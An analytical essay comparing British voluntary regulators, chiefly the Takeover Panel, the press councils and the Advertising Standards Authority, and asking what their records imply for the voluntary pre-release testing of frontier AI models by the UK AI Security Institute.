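# When voluntary oversight of frontier AI developers survives and when it collapses

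## Three British regulators without legal powers, and voluntary testing of AI models

A non-statutory regulator makes and applies rules for an industry without powers from an Act of Parliament. Britain has relied on such regulators for company takeovers, newspapers and advertising, with very different results. The Takeover Panel operated without statutory powers from 1968 until 2006, and City of London financial firms mostly obeyed it. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) has ruled on printed advertisements since 1962. Newspaper publishers had a succession of regulators over the same decades, and official inquiries judged each one inadequate.

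All three industries answered to the same Parliament and courts, so the difference must come from the industries or the design of their regulators. The question now matters for AI too, because the British government body that tests the most capable models before release has no power to make developers hand them over.

### What each regulator does

A takeover bid is an offer to buy a company's shares from its shareholders and so gain control of it. The leading case on the Panel, the Court of Appeal's *R v Panel on Takeovers and Mergers ex parte Datafin plc* (1987), arose from rival bids for McCorquodale, a printing firm. In September 1986 Norton Opax offered McCorquodale's shareholders either its own shares, worth 290p for each McCorquodale share, or 260p in cash. Datafin, which some of McCorquodale's managers had formed, offered 300p in cash. Norton Opax raised its cash price to 303.3p, and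 Datafin raised its own to 315p. Then the Kuwait Investment Office, which stood to gain financially if Norton Opax won, bought McCorquodale shares at 12.2p above Norton Opax's cash price and used them to accept Norton Opax's offer. Datafin complained that Norton Opax and the Kuwait Investment Office were acting in concert, in breach of the rules.

Complaints like this go to the Takeover Panel, which writes and applies the Takeover Code. The Panel says the Code's main purpose is to ensure that shareholders in the target company are treated fairly and equally and can decide on a bid for themselves. Shareholders judge whether the bid is good business, and the government handles questions of competition or national security. In Datafin's case, the Panel found too little evidence of any agreement and dismissed the complaint, and the court let the decision stand. The Panel then had about twelve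 members, most of them appointed by associations of banks, insurers, pension funds, accountants and others, and the Bank of England chose the chairman. The Panel had no statutory powers and no contract with the firms it regulated, and Sir John Donaldson, the senior judge, remarked that it worked "without visible means of legal support".

The General Council of the Press, the Press Council and the Press Complaints Commission (PCC) regulated the British press in turn. They handled complaints about newspapers, chiefly over inaccuracy and intrusion into private lives, and usually from people in the stories. The regulator decided whether the newspaper had behaved badly, then relied on the newspaper to print the finding. The Leveson Inquiry, a judge-led inquiry that followed the phone-hacking scandal and reported in 2012, traced the regulators' history back to the 1940s and found that much the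 same complaints and proposed remedies recurred each time.

The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) judges whether advertisements mislead, harm or offend. A separate industry committee writes the codes the ASA applies, and a small levy on advertising space funds the system. An advertiser that loses a ruling has to withdraw or change the advertisement, and publishers may refuse to sell space to one that keeps breaking the rules. The ASA says it received fewer than 100 complaints from the public in its first year and now receives more than 30,000 a year, partly because its remit has grown to include television, radio and companies' own websites.

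| Year | Industry | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | Press | A Royal Commission recommends a General Council of the Press, with some members from outside the industry |
| 1953 | Press | Publishers set up the General Council, without the outside members |
| 1961 | Advertising | Advertisers, agencies and media produce their first code |
| 1962 | Advertising | The ASA begins work |
| 1963 | Press | The General Council becomes the Press Council and admits outside members |
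| 1968 | Takeovers | The Takeover Panel begins work |
| 1974 | Advertising | The industry introduces the levy |
| 1986 | Takeovers | The Court of Appeal decides that courts may review the Panel's rulings |
| 1988 | Advertising | New regulations let the ASA refer stubborn offenders to the Office of Fair Trading |
| 1991 | Press | The PCC replaces the Press Council |
| 1993 | Press | A government-commissioned review declares that the PCC has failed |
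| 1995 | Press | The government declines to create a statutory press tribunal |
| 2004 | Advertising | Ofcom, the communications regulator, hands the ASA responsibility for television and radio advertisements |
| 2006 | Takeovers | The Companies Act gives the Panel a statutory basis |
| 2013 | Advertising | Trading Standards takes over from the Office of Fair Trading |
| 2014 | Press | The PCC closes and the Independent Press Standards Organisation takes its place |

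### Testing AI models by consent

Frontier developers are companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Pre-deployment testing is an outside examination of a model's abilities and safeguards before its release. In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, does this testing. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests models under agreements with developers. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI cannot compel a company to share a model and relies on goodwill. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, adds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to a model, or that anyone will act when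 AISI and the company disagree about safety.

Like the three older bodies, AISI depends on the consent of firms that could legally refuse. But it is not a regulator, the industry did not create it, and it does not write a code of practice or punish anyone.

### Terms

Self-regulation is regulation in which the industry writes, pays for or enforces the rules. The PCC is a clear example, since newspaper editors wrote its code and publishers' associations funded it. Donaldson thought the word could describe either people who keep to a standard because they believe it is right or in their long-term interest, or a group that uses its collective power to force a code on its members and everyone else. He saw the Panel as the second kind. The distinction matters for any comparison with AI, because a bidder never joins the Panel and so can't resign from it.

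In co-regulation, a statutory regulator hands day-to-day work to an industry body but keeps the final power. British television advertising has worked this way since 2004. Viewers complain about commercials to the ASA, but if a broadcaster keeps showing advertisements that breach the code, Ofcom can fine it or take away its licence.

A non-statutory regulator has a legal backstop if it can refer those who defy it to a public authority with legal powers. If a shop repeats a misleading claim on its posters and ignores the ASA's ruling, the ASA can refer the case to Trading Standards for legal action. The ASA had no legal backstop for its first 26 years, and it now describes referral as a last resort that it rarely needs.

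A gatekeeper is a firm that can shut an offender out of a market because others need its services. Banks and stockbrokers are the gatekeepers of takeovers. In its gravest sanction, the cold-shoulder statement, the Panel tells them not to act for a named person in takeovers. They have a legal reason to comply, because the rules of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British finance under statute, also forbid them to act for such people. The FCA (2024) reminded firms of this after a set of Panel rulings. The Court of Appeal had already described the Panel in 1986 as part of a governmental framework with "a periphery of statutory powers and penalties" around it. The Panel had no legal powers of its own, but the law backed it, so its record is weak evidence for what an industry would do without any legal backing.

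Durability, finally, means how long all the major firms keep taking part and obeying, including when a ruling goes against them. Adverse rulings are the main test, because a firm can easily follow a ruling it agrees with. In 1993 the Sunday Mirror printed photographs of the Princess of Wales exercising in a private gym. The PCC's chairman publicly rebuked the paper, which then left the PCC, though it later returned. Withdrawal from a voluntary scheme is called exit. The PCC stayed open throughout, so any list of surviving institutions would include it, even though a major newspaper had left over a single adverse ruling.

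### Four outcomes that "survival" can hide

A regulator's age alone is weak evidence of whether it works. The General Council of the Press and its successor, the Press Council, together lasted from 1953 to the end of 1990, almost exactly as long as the Takeover Panel operated without a statute. Four outcomes need to be distinguished.

A regulator may last and firms may obey it. The ASA is the clearest case. It regularly finds in its surveys that more than 97% of advertisements comply with the codes. But this is the ASA's own figure, and it covers all advertisers, including many who never had a reason to break a rule. Counting how many advertisers comply after losing a ruling would be a harder test. The evidence for the Panel is less direct. It had used its most serious sanction only twice before a case in January 2017 (Burges Salmon, *Takeover Code*, 2017), which could mean either that firms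 followed the rules or that the Panel was reluctant to punish them.

A regulator may also gain a statutory basis without having failed. The Panel gained one in 2006, though voluntary takeover regulation had not broken down. According to the official notes to the *Companies Act 2006* (2006), the change was meant to bring British takeover rules into line with a European directive. Parliament gave the Panel powers to demand documents and to enforce rulings through the courts, but left it considerable freedom to run itself and expected its staff to carry on as before.

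Press regulators have most often been replaced, but a new body can have the same weakness as the old one. In 1990 a committee under Sir David Calcutt, a senior barrister, advised the government to replace the Press Council with a new body, which would have 18 months to prove itself. Publishers had the Press Complaints Commission (PCC) running by January 1991, but they left out parts of the design. Calcutt had wanted an independent commission to appoint the members, for instance, but the first chairman appointed them himself. Two years later Calcutt judged that the PCC was not an effective regulator either.

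In the remaining outcome, the regulator survives but firms ignore it, as happened to the Press Council in the 1980s. Its last chairman, Sir Louis Blom-Cooper, told the Leveson Inquiry that it failed because newspapers routinely attacked and undermined its rulings in their own pages. Outsiders can easily miss this failure because the regulator still receives complaints and issues rulings. Voluntary testing of AI models could fail in the same way if developers kept sending models to AISI but released them whatever the testers found.

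### Six questions to ask of every regime

1. Why do firms join? The advertising industry wanted the public to trust advertisements, and it also had a government committee weighing up a statutory regulator on the American pattern. That committee decided against one in 1961, on condition that the voluntary scheme worked. Newspaper publishers spent over three years on the Royal Commission's proposals of 1949 and came to an agreement only after a backbench MP, C. J. Simmons, introduced a bill in November 1952 to set up a press council by law.

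2. Who punishes offenders? In takeovers it is banks and brokers, and in advertising it is the media that sell the space. In both cases the firm that imposes the penalty is a different firm from the offender. A newspaper that lost before the Press Council was itself the publisher of the ruling against it.

3. Who pays? A separate board collects the advertising levy, and the ASA says that this secures its independence. Publishers set up a finance board for the PCC too, and Calcutt still called the PCC a body "financed by the industry, dominated by the industry". Keeping the regulator's hands off the collection of money is evidently not enough. AISI, as a government body, does not have this problem.

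4. Who can see the evidence? Anyone can look at a poster or read a newspaper article. Dealings behind a takeover are harder to see, and until 2006 the Panel had no legal power to obtain documents about them. An unreleased AI model is harder still, because it sits on its developer's computers and an outside tester has nothing to examine until the developer grants access.

5. Who can leave, and at what cost? The Sunday Mirror went on publishing after its exit from the PCC. A bidder for a British listed company has no such option while its bankers respect the Panel. With AI the decision may not even be the developer's alone. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed a report by Politico that the White House had asked the two companies to keep new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s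 testing of AI models* (2026) carried the news in October that Washington had dropped the request. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days.

6. What will the state do if the voluntary scheme fails? Inquiries in 1962, 1977 and 1990 each told the press that legislation might follow if it did not reform. When Calcutt recommended a statutory tribunal outright in 1993, ministers took two years to reply and then said no. On AI, the Commons committee lists the lack of statutory powers to obtain models among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory independent testing in December 2026, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), on the ground that a British law passed alone could cost the country access to technology developed abroad.

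## Why competing firms agree to be regulated

Rules cost money to follow, and a firm that accepts them voluntarily gives up tactics that a rival might keep. Kershaw (2015), in *Corporate Law and Self-Regulation*, argues that firms accept them when self-regulation is cheaper than the state regulation they expect. If an industry's conduct is causing public anger, firms may expect the government to legislate. They then compare the cost of agreeing on rules and running their own scheme with the cost of state regulation, discounted for the chance that it never comes. Kershaw treats this comparison as secondary, however, because firms can act on it only if the state is willing to let them regulate themselves.

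Suppose that a voluntary code would cost a firm 3 and a statute would cost it 10. (All figures here are invented.) The firm joins the code if it puts the chance of a statute above 30 per cent, because staying out then has an expected cost of more than 3. At 50 per cent the expected cost of staying out is 5, so the firm joins, but at 20 per cent it is only 2, so the firm doesn't.

This assumes that the code removes the threat of a statute altogether. If the code only cuts the chance of a statute from 50 to 30 per cent, a firm that joins pays 3 for the code and still faces an expected cost of 3 from the statute. The total of 6 is more than the 5 it would expect to pay without a code. So the threat gives firms a reason to join only if they believe that a statute is likely without a code and that a good code would prevent it. Newspaper publishers heard threats of legislation for decades without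 seeing a statute, so they had reason to think one unlikely. Britain's business secretary weakened the same incentive for AI developers when he rejected compulsory testing of AI models in December 2026, though developers may have other incentives.

A voluntary code also suits some firms better than others. If it would burden some important firms more than a statute would, they will stay out unless the others soften the rules or somebody pressures them to join. Kershaw expects agreement to be easier where firms are similar and close together, as London's merchant banks were in the 1950s and 1960s. Merchant banks, now usually called investment banks, advised companies on takeovers and helped them sell new shares.

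### Why a firm may want a code and still break it

Now suppose there are ten such firms, and each one that breaks the code adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a statute. A firm that breaks the code saves the 3 it would have spent on complying and adds only 0.5 to its expected costs, which is 5 per cent of the 10 a statute would cost it. It is therefore 2.5 better off, whatever the other nine firms do.

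| Firms that cheat | Chance of a statute | Expected cost to a firm that complies | Expected cost to a firm that cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3 | – |
| 1 | 5% | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 45% | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 50% | – | 5 |

If all ten firms reason this way, each expects to lose 5, although each would have lost only 3 if they had all complied. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A guaranteed penalty of more than 2.5 for each breach would remove the incentive to breach, but somebody would have to catch offenders and impose it.

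The regulation of British takeovers is a useful test of this reasoning. In 1959, the City of London's financial firms wrote a takeover code with no body to enforce it. In 1968, they wrote another, with a Panel to apply it.

### Two takeover battles and the Notes of 1959

In a hostile takeover, a bidder makes its offer directly to shareholders against the wishes of the company's directors. *Who Writes the Rules for Hostile Takeovers, and Why?* (Armour and Skeel, 2006) dates the first successful one in Britain to early 1953. The financier Charles Clore bid for the shoe retailer J. Sears after realising that its city-centre property was worth far more than its accounts showed. The directors promised bigger dividends, but most shareholders sold to Clore.

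Later that year another financier, Harold Samuel, began buying shares in the company that owned the Savoy Hotel. He planned to turn one of its other hotels, the Berkeley, into offices. The directors sold the Berkeley to a new company and leased it back on condition that it remained a hotel. They gave the voting shares in the new company to the trustees of the Savoy's pension fund, one of whom was the Savoy's chairman. Even if Samuel won control of the Savoy company, he would be unable to convert the Berkeley.

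Shareholders had no say in this. The Board of Trade, then the government department responsible for commerce, ordered an investigation by a barrister, E. Milner Holland. He concluded that the directors had acted in good faith but gone too far by leaving shareholders unable to reverse the decision. His report was not binding, and another leading barrister had already told the directors that the scheme was lawful.

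The battle for British Aluminium in 1958 was more damaging to the City because its banks fought each other in public. The Aluminum Company of America (Alcoa) competed for the company against a partnership between the British firm Tube Investments and the American firm Reynolds Metals. British Aluminium's directors rejected the partnership and agreed to issue Alcoa new shares amounting to a third of the company. They told shareholders only after the partnership had made clear that it would approach the shareholders directly.

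On New Year's Eve fourteen City institutions, led by the merchant banks Hambros and Lazards, tried to help the directors by offering to buy half of any investor's shares in British Aluminium, provided the investor kept the other half until the partnership's bid had lapsed. The partnership raised its price, bought shares heavily in the market and won, leaving its opponents in the City as minority shareholders in a company it controlled.

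In July 1959 the Governor of the Bank of England secretly invited trade associations representing merchant banks, commercial banks, investors and the Stock Exchange to write a code of conduct for takeovers. The state had owned the Bank since the 1940s, but the Bank supervised the City mainly through informal pressure. Armour and Skeel think fear of legislation partly prompted the invitation. Shortly afterwards the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, announced a review of company law.

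The code appeared that October as the Notes on Amalgamation of British Businesses. Its main principle was clear enough: shareholders should decide for themselves whether to sell, and should have the information and time to do so. But Kershaw calls many of the details "comically ambiguous". Companies should make "every effort" to avoid disturbing the market, shareholders should have "adequate time (say three weeks)" to accept an offer, and it was "desirable" that a bidder offer to buy all the shares. Nobody had the job of enforcing the Notes, even after a revision in 1963.

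Merchant banks then behaved much like the hypothetical firms in the table. Kershaw argues that the banks had a long-term interest in a code they controlled. But each bank also had clients who wanted to win a particular takeover, and in several prominent cases banks helped them get around the Notes.

Two of the worst cases came in 1967. The directors of Cook & Watts agreed to issue a majority of the company's ordinary shares to their preferred bidder in exchange for one of the bidder's subsidiaries. A few months later the directors of Metal Industries did something similar. They wanted to merge with Thorn Electrical Industries, but a rival, Aberdare Holdings, had already acquired 53 per cent of the shares. Prentice recounts in *Take-Over Bids* that the directors issued five million new shares to Thorn in return for a subsidiary, which cut Aberdare's holding to 32 per cent. The directors of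 British Aluminium had used much the same tactic almost nine years earlier, and the City had written the Notes in response. In July 1967 *The Economist* called the Notes "a dead letter".

### The Code and Panel of 1968

Newspapers now called for a British version of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets under statute. The prime minister, Harold Wilson, disagreed. In a speech that July he said it was the City's job to make sure takeovers followed clear rules. Within days the Bank of England recalled its working party, "as a matter of urgency" according to *The Role of the City Panel on Take-overs and Mergers*, a 1978 article.

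The working party finished the Takeover Code by the end of March 1968. It contained ten general principles and thirty-five rules, many of them written in response to a recent scandal. Directors who faced a bid could no longer issue shares, sell important assets or sign significant contracts without shareholders' approval. The Takeover Panel began work at the same time, with nine members from the City's associations and a small staff from the Bank. Its chairman was a former deputy governor of the Bank.

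The Panel nearly failed in its first year, when it had 575 cases and no full-time members. One of the hardest cases concerned Gallaher, a tobacco company. American Tobacco offered 35 shillings a share, but only for half of each shareholder's holding. It bought all the shares held by a group of City institutions at that price, after an earlier sale had failed and left the institutions with them. An institution with 100 shares therefore received £175, while an ordinary investor with 100 shares received £87.50 for half of them and kept the rest, which were apparently worth no more than £62.50. This broke the Code's rule on equal treatment, but Prentice records that the offenders "went unscathed".

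Some City of London institutions openly denied the Takeover Panel's authority. In a letter of August 1968, the Governor of the Bank of England described the Takeover Code as a "memorandum of guidance" that could not be a legal document (Bank of England, *Take-overs and mergers*, 1968). He thought its usefulness depended on whether the people using it accepted its aims.

The government then increased the pressure. In November, MPs asked about setting up a statutory commission (Hansard 1968). Anthony Crosland, the minister in charge of the Board of Trade, replied that the Bank was planning to strengthen the Code and the Panel and that his department might reinforce them. A month later another minister, Edmund Dell, told the Commons that it would be "much better" if a voluntary system could be made to work (Hansard 1968). The government also made clear that it would have to legislate if the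 Panel did not reform quickly, according to Armour and Skeel.

In 1969 the Takeover Panel gained a full-time staff, an appeal committee and penalties that the City of London's associations agreed to impose on their own members. The Panel's *City Code on Take-overs and Mergers* (1969) includes a notice from the Stock Exchange's council requiring member firms to obey the Code "both in letter and in spirit".

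### What changed between 1959 and 1968

Both times, the Bank of England called the meetings, merchant bankers led the drafting, and the main principle was that shareholders should decide. The obvious differences in 1968 were the precise rules and the Panel to apply them. Because these arrived together, the failure of the Notes cannot show which mattered more. Even with both in place, City firms defied the Panel in its first year until the penalties became serious.

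The banks' own business had also changed. Before British Aluminium, merchant banks had almost always sided with company directors, but that defeat persuaded them that they could earn money from hostile bids too. A bank that sometimes advises bidders and sometimes advises targets has less reason to want rules that favour either side, but it does have reason to want rules that make its advice necessary. Under the modern Code, for example, a bidder that offers cash cannot announce a firm bid until its financial adviser has confirmed that the money is available.

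Company managers were also less hostile to takeovers by 1968. Their main organisations had taken no part in the principal discussions over the Notes, but the Confederation of British Industry, which represents employers, joined the working party on the Code. Many companies grew by merger during the 1960s, and by then a manager was as likely to make a bid as to face one.

It is less clear that the threat of a statute had grown enough to explain the new Code. Armour and Skeel call the outcome "coerced self-regulation" and say the government had clearly threatened to intervene. Prentice also writes of "veiled threats" before the Code appeared, but the parliamentary debate he cites as evidence took place in October 1968, seven months after the Code. Wilson had rejected statutory rules before the City started drafting. Kershaw thinks the threat was increasing in the late 1960s but that intervention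 was still extremely unlikely.

If Kershaw is right about that, the cost comparison predicts that firms would have joined only if the Code cost them very little. Merchant banks may even have profited from it. If a code costs a bank 3 to follow but brings in fees worth 5 (again, invented figures), the bank will want the code even if it sees no chance of a statute. It will also want to cheat when a client's bid depends on it, so somebody still has to make the banks act together. In Kershaw's account, the Bank of England did this, backed by the government's expectation that the City would sort it out. The threat of legislation seems to explain the repair of the Panel in 1969 better than its creation in 1968.

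### Investors or bankers?

Armour and Skeel give most of the credit for the British rules to institutional investors, such as pension funds and insurers, which invest other people's money. These investors had become much more important since the mid-1950s, largely because of tax. For most of the period from the Second World War to 1979, the top tax rate on an individual's investment income was about 90 per cent, while pension funds paid no tax on dividends, so shares moved steadily from private owners to institutions.

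During the British Aluminium battle, a group of these investors met and agreed that directors should not issue large blocks of shares without shareholders' approval. In February 1959 the Association of Investment Trusts published a similar principle, with the support of the British Insurance Association. Both associations then helped to write the Notes. Armour and Skeel also compare Britain with the United States, where institutions held far fewer shares in the 1960s and none gave evidence to Congress on its 1968 takeover law. American rules later gave directors much more freedom to resist bids. In a shorter article, Armour and Skeel found that 43 per cent of hostile bids for British companies succeeded between 1990 and 2005, against 24 per cent in the United States.

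Kershaw accepts that the growth of institutional investors mattered, because it made hostile bids more common and so gave bankers a new source of income. But he describes the investors as an "interested observer" in the rule-making. The Issuing Houses Association, which represented merchant banks, wrote the first draft of the Notes. A subcommittee of four merchant bankers, from Rothschilds, Hill Samuel, Morgan Grenfell and Minster Trust, did most of the work on the Code.

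Kershaw also doubts that investors were organised enough to lead. In July 1967 *The Times* was still suggesting that insurers, pension funds and investment trusts might form a committee to protect their common interests. They were not obvious champions of equal treatment either, since in several disputed bids they had accepted better prices than small shareholders could get. The Gallaher affair also suggests that investors did not lead.

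Kershaw argues that bankers wrote a code that strongly favoured shareholders because British company law already did. Armour and Skeel disagree, and describe English court decisions on takeovers as friendly to managers. The Savoy affair does not settle the question, because two leading barristers reached opposite views of the same scheme.

Kershaw has the better evidence on who ran the process, because the four drafters' names are on record and all of them worked for merchant banks. But investors had publicly stated the central rule before the Bank's working party first met, which supports Armour and Skeel on where the rule came from. The bankers also had a commercial reason to listen, because they relied on the same investors to buy the new shares they sold for clients.

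### What the British state expected, and why Brazil was different

Kershaw thinks that none of this would have happened under a government that saw regulation as its own job. In the 1950s and 1960s, British politicians, civil servants and businesspeople generally expected an industry to solve the problems it had caused. The state would encourage and press the industry to act, and sometimes set up a committee, but it legislated only when a problem was very large. During the British Aluminium battle, Macmillan thought "it would be a grave political error to interfere". Governments treated disputes between employers and trade unions similarly until the tradition began to fade in the late 1960s.

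In the United States, by contrast, the SEC had existed since the 1930s, and Congress gave it more powers when hostile bids became controversial. It is much harder for an industry to argue that it should regulate itself when a public body already does similar work.

Brazil had neither the British tradition nor a Bank of England to push firms together, and its voluntary takeover code won only partial support. Kershaw describes the code, which a group of Brazilian financial organisations had recently created on the British model. The stock exchange and associations representing investors and financial firms supported it, but ABRASCA, the association of listed companies, stayed out after long negotiations. Brazil also already had a securities regulator, and the code's creators had to state that it was no substitute for that regulator or for the law.

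Kershaw suggests that ABRASCA stayed away because of a rule on price. Anyone whose purchases took them past a threshold, which each company set at between 20 and 30 per cent of its shares, had to offer to buy the rest at the highest price they had paid in the previous twelve months. Many Brazilian companies have a family or other large shareholder in control, and buyers will often pay extra for such a holding because control comes with it. Suppose the shares normally trade at 10 and a buyer is willing to pay the controlling family 15 (figures invented). Under the rule the buyer must also offer 15 to everybody else, so the buyer may offer the family less or give up the purchase.

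These owners were therefore better off without the code, and Brazil's government was not threatening them with anything stricter. Britain adopted a similar rule in the 1970s, but by then far fewer of its listed companies had a controlling shareholder to object. Kershaw thinks a period shorter than twelve months, or a price set at a percentage of the highest paid, could have persuaded ABRASCA to join.

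## How the Takeover Panel enforces its rules

The Takeover Panel does most of its enforcement while a bid is under way, often before anyone has broken a rule. Its staff, known as the Executive, include permanent employees and people on loan from banks and law firms. Bidders announced 61 firm offers in the year to March 2024, according to the Panel's *2023-2024 Annual Report* (2024). Kershaw says every deal has a case officer, who is supposedly available day and night.

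### From approach to completion

An investment firm that wants to buy a listed company for cash might hire a bank as its financial adviser and approach the company's directors in private. The bank works for the bidder, but the Code also gives it "a particular responsibility" for keeping its client within the rules. If either has any doubt about a rule, it must ask the Executive. The Takeover Panel's *Ruling of the Hearings Committee* (2019), on Rangers football club, points out that a lawyer's opinion is no substitute for asking.

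If the target's share price suddenly jumps, news of the talks may have leaked. The bank has to judge whether to announce that an offer is possible, but the Panel makes the final decision. After an announcement, the bidder normally has 28 days to make a firm offer or withdraw, and a bidder that withdraws usually cannot make an offer for six months. In 2006 a Goldman Sachs investment group said that it was still reviewing its options after BAA, the airport operator, had rejected its proposal. The Panel told the group to bid or withdraw. The group complied with the ruling, according to Mukwiri's *The Myth of Tactical Litigation in UK Takeovers*.

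Before making a firm cash offer, a bidder must have its bank, or another adviser acceptable to the Panel, confirm publicly that the bidder can pay for every share. The Panel does not tell the bank what proof to demand. If the money is missing, the bank may have to pay, unless it can show that it acted responsibly and took all reasonable steps to check. A sensible bank will therefore refuse to vouch for a client whose money it cannot access.

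Shareholders then decide whether to sell. In a simple cash offer, the bidder succeeds if its own shares and those of the shareholders who accept carry more than half the votes. Otherwise the offer lapses. A bidder may have reserved the right to withdraw if the target's business suffers severe harm, but the Panel decides whether the harm is severe enough to let it do so.

The Executive can intervene within days. On 5 September 2026 Spire Healthcare, a private hospital company, announced that it had agreed to a cash offer from a consortium. Four days later Bridgemere Securities, which was acting in concert with the bidder, announced that it had sold about 5.57 per cent of Spire's shares without getting the Panel's consent or giving the public 24 hours' notice, both of which were required. On 11 September the Executive barred the bidder and its allies from buying any more Spire shares, and barred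 the bidder from changing its offer except in exceptional circumstances. Both Spire and the bidder accepted this, according to the Panel's announcement in Investegate's *Spire Healthcare*. The bidder might therefore have been unable to respond to a higher rival offer, even though the forbidden sale was Bridgemere's, which gives bidders good reason to monitor their allies.

A party that disputes a ruling can ask the Panel's Hearings Committee to review it, and can then appeal to the independent Takeover Appeal Board. The Hearings Committee can sit at short notice with only five members. Its chair can refuse to convene it if he or she thinks a challenge is hopeless. In 2025 a group of investors wanted to contest a ruling about TPIL, an investment company. HSF Kramer's *UK Public M&A Monthly Activity Update September 2025* (2025) reports that the chair thought the Executive was "plainly correct"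 and refused to convene the committee.

The Panel also makes sure that bidders know it is watching. Kershaw describes a court hearing on whether to approve an agreed takeover of Expro, an oil services company. A possible rival bidder, Halliburton, had promised not to bid unless the judge refused approval. The Panel had no part in the judge's decision but paid a barrister to attend. According to Kershaw, a hint from Halliburton about its price would have broken the Code, and the Panel wanted Halliburton to know that somebody was listening. He calls this a surveillance culture, though he admits that nobody has documented it systematically.

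### Private censure, public censure and the cold shoulder

The Executive restricted Spire's bidder to keep the bid fair. The Panel can also punish people. Its mildest penalty is a private censure, a reprimand that only the offender hears. A public censure names the offender, and Kershaw, writing in 2015, found only one in the previous five years. The most serious penalty is the cold-shoulder statement, in which the Hearings Committee declares that someone is unlikely to comply with the Code. The Panel can also withdraw permissions it has granted, or report an offender to another regulator or a professional body.

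In December 2016 the Panel cold-shouldered Bob Morton, a veteran financier, and John Garner, who ran an online retail business, after they repeatedly misled the Executive during an investigation. Morton or his family's companies had invested heavily in the business, according to Thrings' *Serial AIM Investor Cold Shouldered by the Panel*.

A cold-shoulder statement works only if banks and brokers act on it. In the Panel's early years, their trade associations agreed to punish any member that dealt with a cold-shouldered person, and the Board of Trade backed this for the dealers it licensed. Kershaw says that, in theory, many firms could have lost their licences. The Financial Services Authority (the FCA's predecessor) and some professional bodies later wrote the duty not to deal with cold-shouldered people into their own rules, according to the official notes on *Section 952* of the Companies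 Act. Firms must now also warn their senior staff, according to the FCA's *Statement on cold-shoulderings in the matter of MWB Group Holdings plc*.

Kershaw thinks the trade associations' version worked, because compliance was already widespread before the regulators supported it. But the Panel cold-shouldered nobody until 1992, so the associations never had to carry out their threat in the Panel's first 24 years. Firms may have obeyed because of the threat or for other reasons.

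There have been five known cases. Kershaw was right to count two in 2015, and three more have followed.

| Year | Case | People barred | Length of ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Dundee Football Club | One or two | Unlimited |
| 2010 | Principle Capital Investment Trust | Three | Three years |
| 2016 | Bob Morton and John Garner | Two | Six years and two years |
| 2019 | Rangers football club | One | Four years |
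| 2024 | MWB Group | Ten | One to five years |

BCLP's *Takeover Panel sanctions* also calls the MWB case the fifth, and it appears to be the most recent. Counts of the people cold-shouldered differ slightly. Bloomberg's *Takeover Panel Bans 10 From London Mergers in Rare Cold Shoulder* (2024) gives eight before MWB. But One Essex Court, the barristers' chambers that acted for the Executive against Morton and Garner, describes the orders against them as the fifth and sixth, which would make seven before MWB. Adding the 10 people banned in MWB brings the total to 17 or 18.

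Kershaw warns against treating such small numbers as a sign of weak enforcement, because the Executive can stop many breaches before they happen, though only when it knows what is going on. In January 2010, some managers of MWB Group, which owned the Liberty department store and the Malmaison hotels, secretly raised their and their associates' combined stake from about 29.7 per cent to more than 50 per cent. Anyone who reaches 30 per cent has to offer to buy everybody else's shares, but the managers made no offer. They hid the purchases behind sham transactions involving offshore entities. Two of them controlled a stake of about 15 per cent that the market believed was controlled by an independent firm, Audley Capital.

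The Takeover Panel's *Executive Statement on MWB Group Holdings plc* (2024) dates the start of proceedings to December 2022, almost thirteen years after the breach. By then the company no longer existed. Other people may have hidden similar breaches successfully, so the small number of punishments is not proof that nearly everyone follows the rules.

### Why the banks enforce the Code

The people cold-shouldered since 2010 include investors, company directors and lawyers, but nobody from a major London bank. Kershaw argues that the banks behave well because the Code makes them money. He calls this "bribing the quarterback", after the player who directs the attack in American football. Financial advisers have a similar role in takeovers, because bidders need them and the deal's lawyers, brokers and accountants organise their work around them.

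Much of the advisers' work exists because of the Code. Besides confirming that the bidder has the cash, they certify profit forecasts, review what the target's managers will earn after the takeover and help decide when to make announcements. Clients also pay for the advisers' knowledge of how the Panel is likely to interpret a rule. Kershaw notes that lawyers new to takeovers are often surprised that clients put these questions to the bankers.

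Banks gain more of this knowledge by lending staff to the Panel. Its head, the director general, is usually a banker on loan. Ian Hart went back to UBS in 2024 after nearly three years in the job, and Omar Faruqui of Barclays replaced him. Bankers also help decide cases. The nine people who heard the Rangers case included one from Goldman Sachs and one from Deutsche Bank.

People at the Panel may go easy on banks they expect to return to. Kershaw accepts that closeness to the firms it regulates can make any self-regulator reluctant to punish them. He thinks the fear of being replaced by a state regulator makes it more willing to do so, but by his own account replacement was a remote prospect when the Panel began. Major banks may be absent from the list of offenders because they obey the rules, or because the Panel prefers to deal with them privately.

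Still, a bank's future income gives it a strong reason to refuse a client who wants to cheat. Suppose, using invented figures, that a bank could earn an extra £5 million by helping a client win through a breach, but would lose £100 million in expected fees from future takeovers if the breach came to light. The bank should expect to lose money by cheating if the chance of discovery is above 5 per cent, and a case officer who follows the deal closely could easily make it that high. The Notes of 1959 had no such officer. A bidder who plans only one takeover doesn't face the same deterrent, because it has no future fees to lose.

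### Why the courts stayed out

Bidders could still have undermined the Panel by asking judges to overrule it. In the Datafin case, the Panel argued that the courts could not review its decisions because its authority did not come from legislation or the Crown. The Court of Appeal disagreed, but Sir John Donaldson said he expected the relationship between the Panel and the court to be "historic rather than contemporaneous". Judges would normally let a decision stand while the bid went ahead. If they later found a mistake, they would tell the Panel how to avoid repeating it, and could lift any punishment based on it.

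Donaldson's reasons were practical. Takeovers move quickly, and thousands of people may trade shares on the assumption that the Panel's rulings are valid. Mukwiri points out that Donaldson's approach also leaves a bidder with no incentive to sue, since even winning would come too late to help.

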